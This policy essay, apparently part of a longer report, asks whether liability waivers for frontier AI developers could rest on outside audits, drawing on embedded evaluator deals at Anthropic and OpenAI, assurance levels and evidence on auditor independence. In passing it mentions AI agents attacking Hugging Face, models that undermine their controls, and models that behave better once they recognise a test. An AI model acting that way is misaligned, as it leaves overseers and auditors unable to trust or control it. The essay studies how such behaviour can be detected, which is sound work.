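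More liability also does not always make the bargain more useful. In the earlier example with an accurate audit, the marginal developer upgrades to get the waiver once claimants can enforce about 95% of the assumed liability. If a reform raised liability above 120% of the assumed level, the upgrade would pay for itself without any waiver. The offer therefore changes this developer's conduct only between about 95% and 120%, and above that range it produces windfall participation. For the careless developer, the range is about 170% to 200%.

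If a legislature strengthened liability and then offered a waiver for passing the weak audit, which passes unimproved developers half the time, it could lose some of the safety work that the stronger liability would have encouraged. At two and a half times the original liability, for example, the careless developer would upgrade if there were no waiver. With the waiver, it would do better to apply without upgrading and hope to pass, and it would not upgrade until liability reached about 2.8 times its original level.

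## Whether AI developers volunteer, and what their audits can detect

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside examiners into their offices without getting liability protection in return. This is the most direct evidence of what frontier developers will accept. What an examiner can find depends largely on the terms the companies agreed to.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the next month that the company had started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as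 Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

An assessment that METR began before the announcement illustrates how such terms work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would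 not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster.

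METR still learned things that no outsider could have. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the company thought, in an unpublished version that METR read, that a speed-up of more than twofold was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. After reviewing an earlier risk report, from February, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the kinds of changes to the public version that METR's updated review anticipated.

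So a developer can tolerate an examiner who publicly disagrees with it. But Anthropic had no liability waiver at stake, and it might have fought harder over the threshold if METR's opinion had decided whether victims could sue.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, strong social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners are backed by a government. Anthropic has set itself a 15 December deadline to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

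### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest announced stay, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo will see selected models, saved versions from partway through training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is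 unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

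Transluce's pilot is shorter and narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and to some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce also plans to report which requests OpenAI refused, which would give readers some idea of what Transluce could not examine.

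Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These conversations are the most likely to expose carelessness, since an employee with something damaging to report may not want OpenAI to know. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors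 over time.

Reputation probably explains much of this. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. This resembles the signalling described earlier, where staying out looks worse once a rival has joined. Political pressure may also have contributed, because both companies connect their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent evaluators.

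### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission promised companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not protection from lawsuits.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

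The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and generally calls for outside evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes summaries where needed, leaving out commercially sensitive details.

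| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | Who publishes | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools and data | METR | Predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models and training records | Apollo | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by staff |
| OpenAI and METR | One large training run | METR | Confidential information |
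| OpenAI and Transluce | A few models and selected internal tests | Transluce, on released models only | Non-public information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Goodfire, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |
| EU code | The most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, in summary | Commercially sensitive details |

### Who is missing

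Google and Meta have also accepted outside assessment, but on weaker terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact information about themselves, and any of them could withdraw at any point without METR revealing it. METR says it has also worked with Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

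None of those three appears to have announced an embedded team like the ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX's AI division and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are not on METR's list. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused, since METR may never have asked them, they may use other evaluators, or they may have joined and quietly left.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that careful developers volunteer and careless ones stay away. If there were six frontier developers, three careful and three careless, and three joined a scheme for reasons unrelated to carefulness, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three careful ones were the three that joined. Even a perfect split would therefore only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and the real split is far from perfect. Meta rejected the EU code but took part in METR's pilot,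 while xAI signed the code's safety chapter but is missing from METR's list.

Testing for selection would also require an independent measure of how careful each developer is. Edelman had SiteAdvisor's data on half a million websites. Nothing similar exists for frontier developers, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its pilot. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with these companies, and that this influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

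The record is more useful on windfall participation, where developers are rewarded for what they already do. Some leading developers already accept outside scrutiny for the sake of their reputations, so a liability waiver that required only this scrutiny would be a windfall for them. To avoid that, the waiver would have to require something they have not yet accepted, such as an examiner with the power to fail them.

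### What developers ask legislators for

Developers' lobbying is evidence of whether they want legal protection. OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would have excused careless developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety documents. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic opposed the bill. The two companies compete for the same customers and face similar lawsuits, so exposure to liability alone does not predict which developers will ask for legal protection.

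By September, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, which would make audits compulsory and give developers no immunity. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI therefore seems willing to accept audits without immunity, at least if its rivals face them too. But the Act would also override several state laws on AI safety, and OpenAI may have wanted that more than the audits.

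Anthropic's proposal complicates its image as the more willing company. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluation, but Anthropic's evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

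A company can welcome an examiner it chose and still resist rules that would let someone else choose. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's fear of an administration that had already targeted it, which is a different motive from wanting to hide poor safety work. Under a waiver, though, the motive would matter little, because a careless developer could easily find a lenient evaluator if evaluators could certify themselves.

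The draft also suggests that developers may fear an order to withdraw a model more than they fear damages. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. An order to withdraw a leading model could cost its developer far more than most lawsuits, and none of the proposed tort waivers would prevent such an order. A developer might therefore accept a demanding audit in exchange for protection from these orders but have little interest in a waiver.

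*Trust but Verify* by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) notes that Ball, who proposed private certifiers, has since joined OpenAI. That does not mean that OpenAI supports his plan.

### Four levels of assurance

A waiver also needs an audit that can tell careful developers from careless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

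| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system appears to have certain properties, if the company's information is right | Yes; the best practice as of January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | The company's main risks and practices appear to be as described | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
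| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | The same, with much less room for hidden problems | No |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, in ways designed to withstand deception | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | No |

METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its interviews and internal data go beyond AAL-1, but METR studied only one kind of risk, and AAL-2 calls for a view of the whole company. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1 because it covers a few models and OpenAI selects the tests for review. Apollo has more time and more material, but it also studies a single subject. An auditor who studies whether models undermine their controls learns little about how well the company protects the models' weights from theft.

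These limits matter most when a careless developer hides its carelessness. An AAL-1 auditor who receives incomplete records may reach the same conclusion about that developer as about a careful one. For now, audits are better at finding dangers that an honest developer has missed than at exposing those that a developer conceals, yet a liability waiver is worth most to a developer with something to hide.

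One response would be to match the protection to the level of the audit. An AAL-1 audit might earn only a rebuttable presumption, which a victim could overcome with evidence the auditor never saw. A full waiver could be withheld until auditors can rule out serious deception. This would greatly reduce the harm from a bad certificate, but it would also reduce the reward for joining, usually losing the developers who were barely willing to join first.

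The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work better than almost anyone but whose organisations would benefit from demand for deeper audits. The contributors state that the two highest levels are not yet achievable, so they do not exaggerate what auditors can do today.

### Models that change after the audit

An accurate audit can go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks", because developers adjust their models and the software around them, and people find new uses for the models. METR published its opinion of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the opinion covered. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also implies that the company had made as much progress in the previous twelve months as it would have made in about two years at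 the earlier rate. An annual certificate could therefore still be in force for models much more capable than any the auditor had seen.

Testing a finished model just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors its models everywhere it uses them. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

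*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's management, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would run all the time.

If a waiver lapsed in the same way, it would create less moral hazard, because a developer could not pass an audit with one model and then release a riskier one under the same protection. But developers would pay for more audits and be less sure of keeping the protection. In the earlier example with an accurate audit, the marginal developer gains only $1.4 million by joining, so one extra review costing $2 million would keep it out. Automated checks might cost less, but someone would still have to decide which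 changes were big enough to end the protection.

### No agreed pass mark

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These descriptions may help readers judge whether an evaluator had enough freedom, but they do not establish how safe a model should be. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. She added that testing a model by itself can miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent.

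METR's disagreement with Anthropic illustrates why a certificate needs a pass mark. Both thought the risk from the July models was low, but METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. An auditor that certified low risk might have passed Anthropic, while one that certified compliance with the company's own policy might have failed it or asked for more evidence. Judging developers by their own promises can therefore penalise those that promise more, because a rival with no such threshold could not have crossed it.

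### Auditors paid by the companies they inspect

Today's assessors mostly avoid taking money from developers. METR took none for its study of Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. A permanent scheme with annual audits would need steady funding, which would presumably come from the developers under a plan like Ball's, in which certifiers compete for clients. The best evidence of how payment by the audited company affects an audit comes from pollution control in India.

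Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

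- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. So out of every 100 plants, auditors would have passed 93, and at least 52 of those would have been breaking the rule. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

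Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the experiment introduced the changes as a package, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

Going by the Gujarat figures, a plant over the limit had roughly an 88% chance of passing. In the earlier worked example, a careless developer applies without improving once its chance of passing exceeds 25%. An 80% cut would lower the 88% to about 18%, too low for that developer to apply without improving. The comparison is rough because frontier developers differ from dye factories, but the gap between the two audit systems is so wide that who pays the auditor could determine whether a waiver attracts careless developers.

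Some of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy. A government could collect fees from developers and assign auditors itself, though with so few qualified organisations, random assignment would often send a developer the same auditor again. Checking the auditors' work would be much harder. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a developer has done enough testing. Rechecks could still catch an auditor who misreports test results or ignores records, and a bonus for accuracy could be based on what those rechecks find.

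Auditors can also depend on developers for access, not only money. METR says that it needs good relationships with the companies it assesses, and a developer can end a voluntary engagement at any time. A central fund would not change that, but an auditor with a legal right of access would have less need to stay on good terms with the developer.

### Audits that meet the standard and excuse failures

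Agreeing on a standard does not guarantee a useful audit either. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. When a sample contains DNA from several people, the software estimates how strongly the sample points to a particular suspect. Laboratories have to test the software before using it in real cases, and ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out how.

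Jin and colleagues examined five publicly available reports of these tests and found that all could count as compliant. Yet the tests repeatedly fell short of the standard's purpose, which was to make laboratories identify where the software fails and limit its use accordingly. The reports avoided describing errors as failures, set no such limits, and left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

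Jin and colleagues attribute much of this to the standard's wording. It leaves important terms undefined and requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. The study covers only five reports. The laboratories were also testing software they already wanted to use, so an independent auditor might have been stricter, but would have had little basis for failing anyone under the same vague standard.

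Courts have relied on such tests in opposite ways. One federal court treated compliance with the standards as a reason to admit the software's results. In two other cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had shown the software could handle. The second approach works only if someone has recorded where the software stops being reliable, and the five reports that Jin and colleagues studied did not include this information.

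The same problem could arise on a larger scale under an immunity law. If a standard required developers to "consider" the risk of biological weapons, a developer could write a few pages on the subject, pass the audit and be immune from negligence claims after an attack. The defendant could still challenge the DNA evidence at trial, but a waiver would end the victim's claim.

The two cases in which judges excluded evidence suggest that a safer design would list the tested conditions in the certificate and limit the waiver to them. If an auditor had tested a model only as a chatbot, its developer would remain fully liable for harm the model caused as an agent with access to a company's computers. Developers would then have a reason to ask for broader tests. They would also have a reason to report failures honestly if the law denied protection for harm from any failure they had concealed. Courts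 would find it hard to decide whether an accident fell within the tested conditions, but they would at least have a record of what the auditor had examined.
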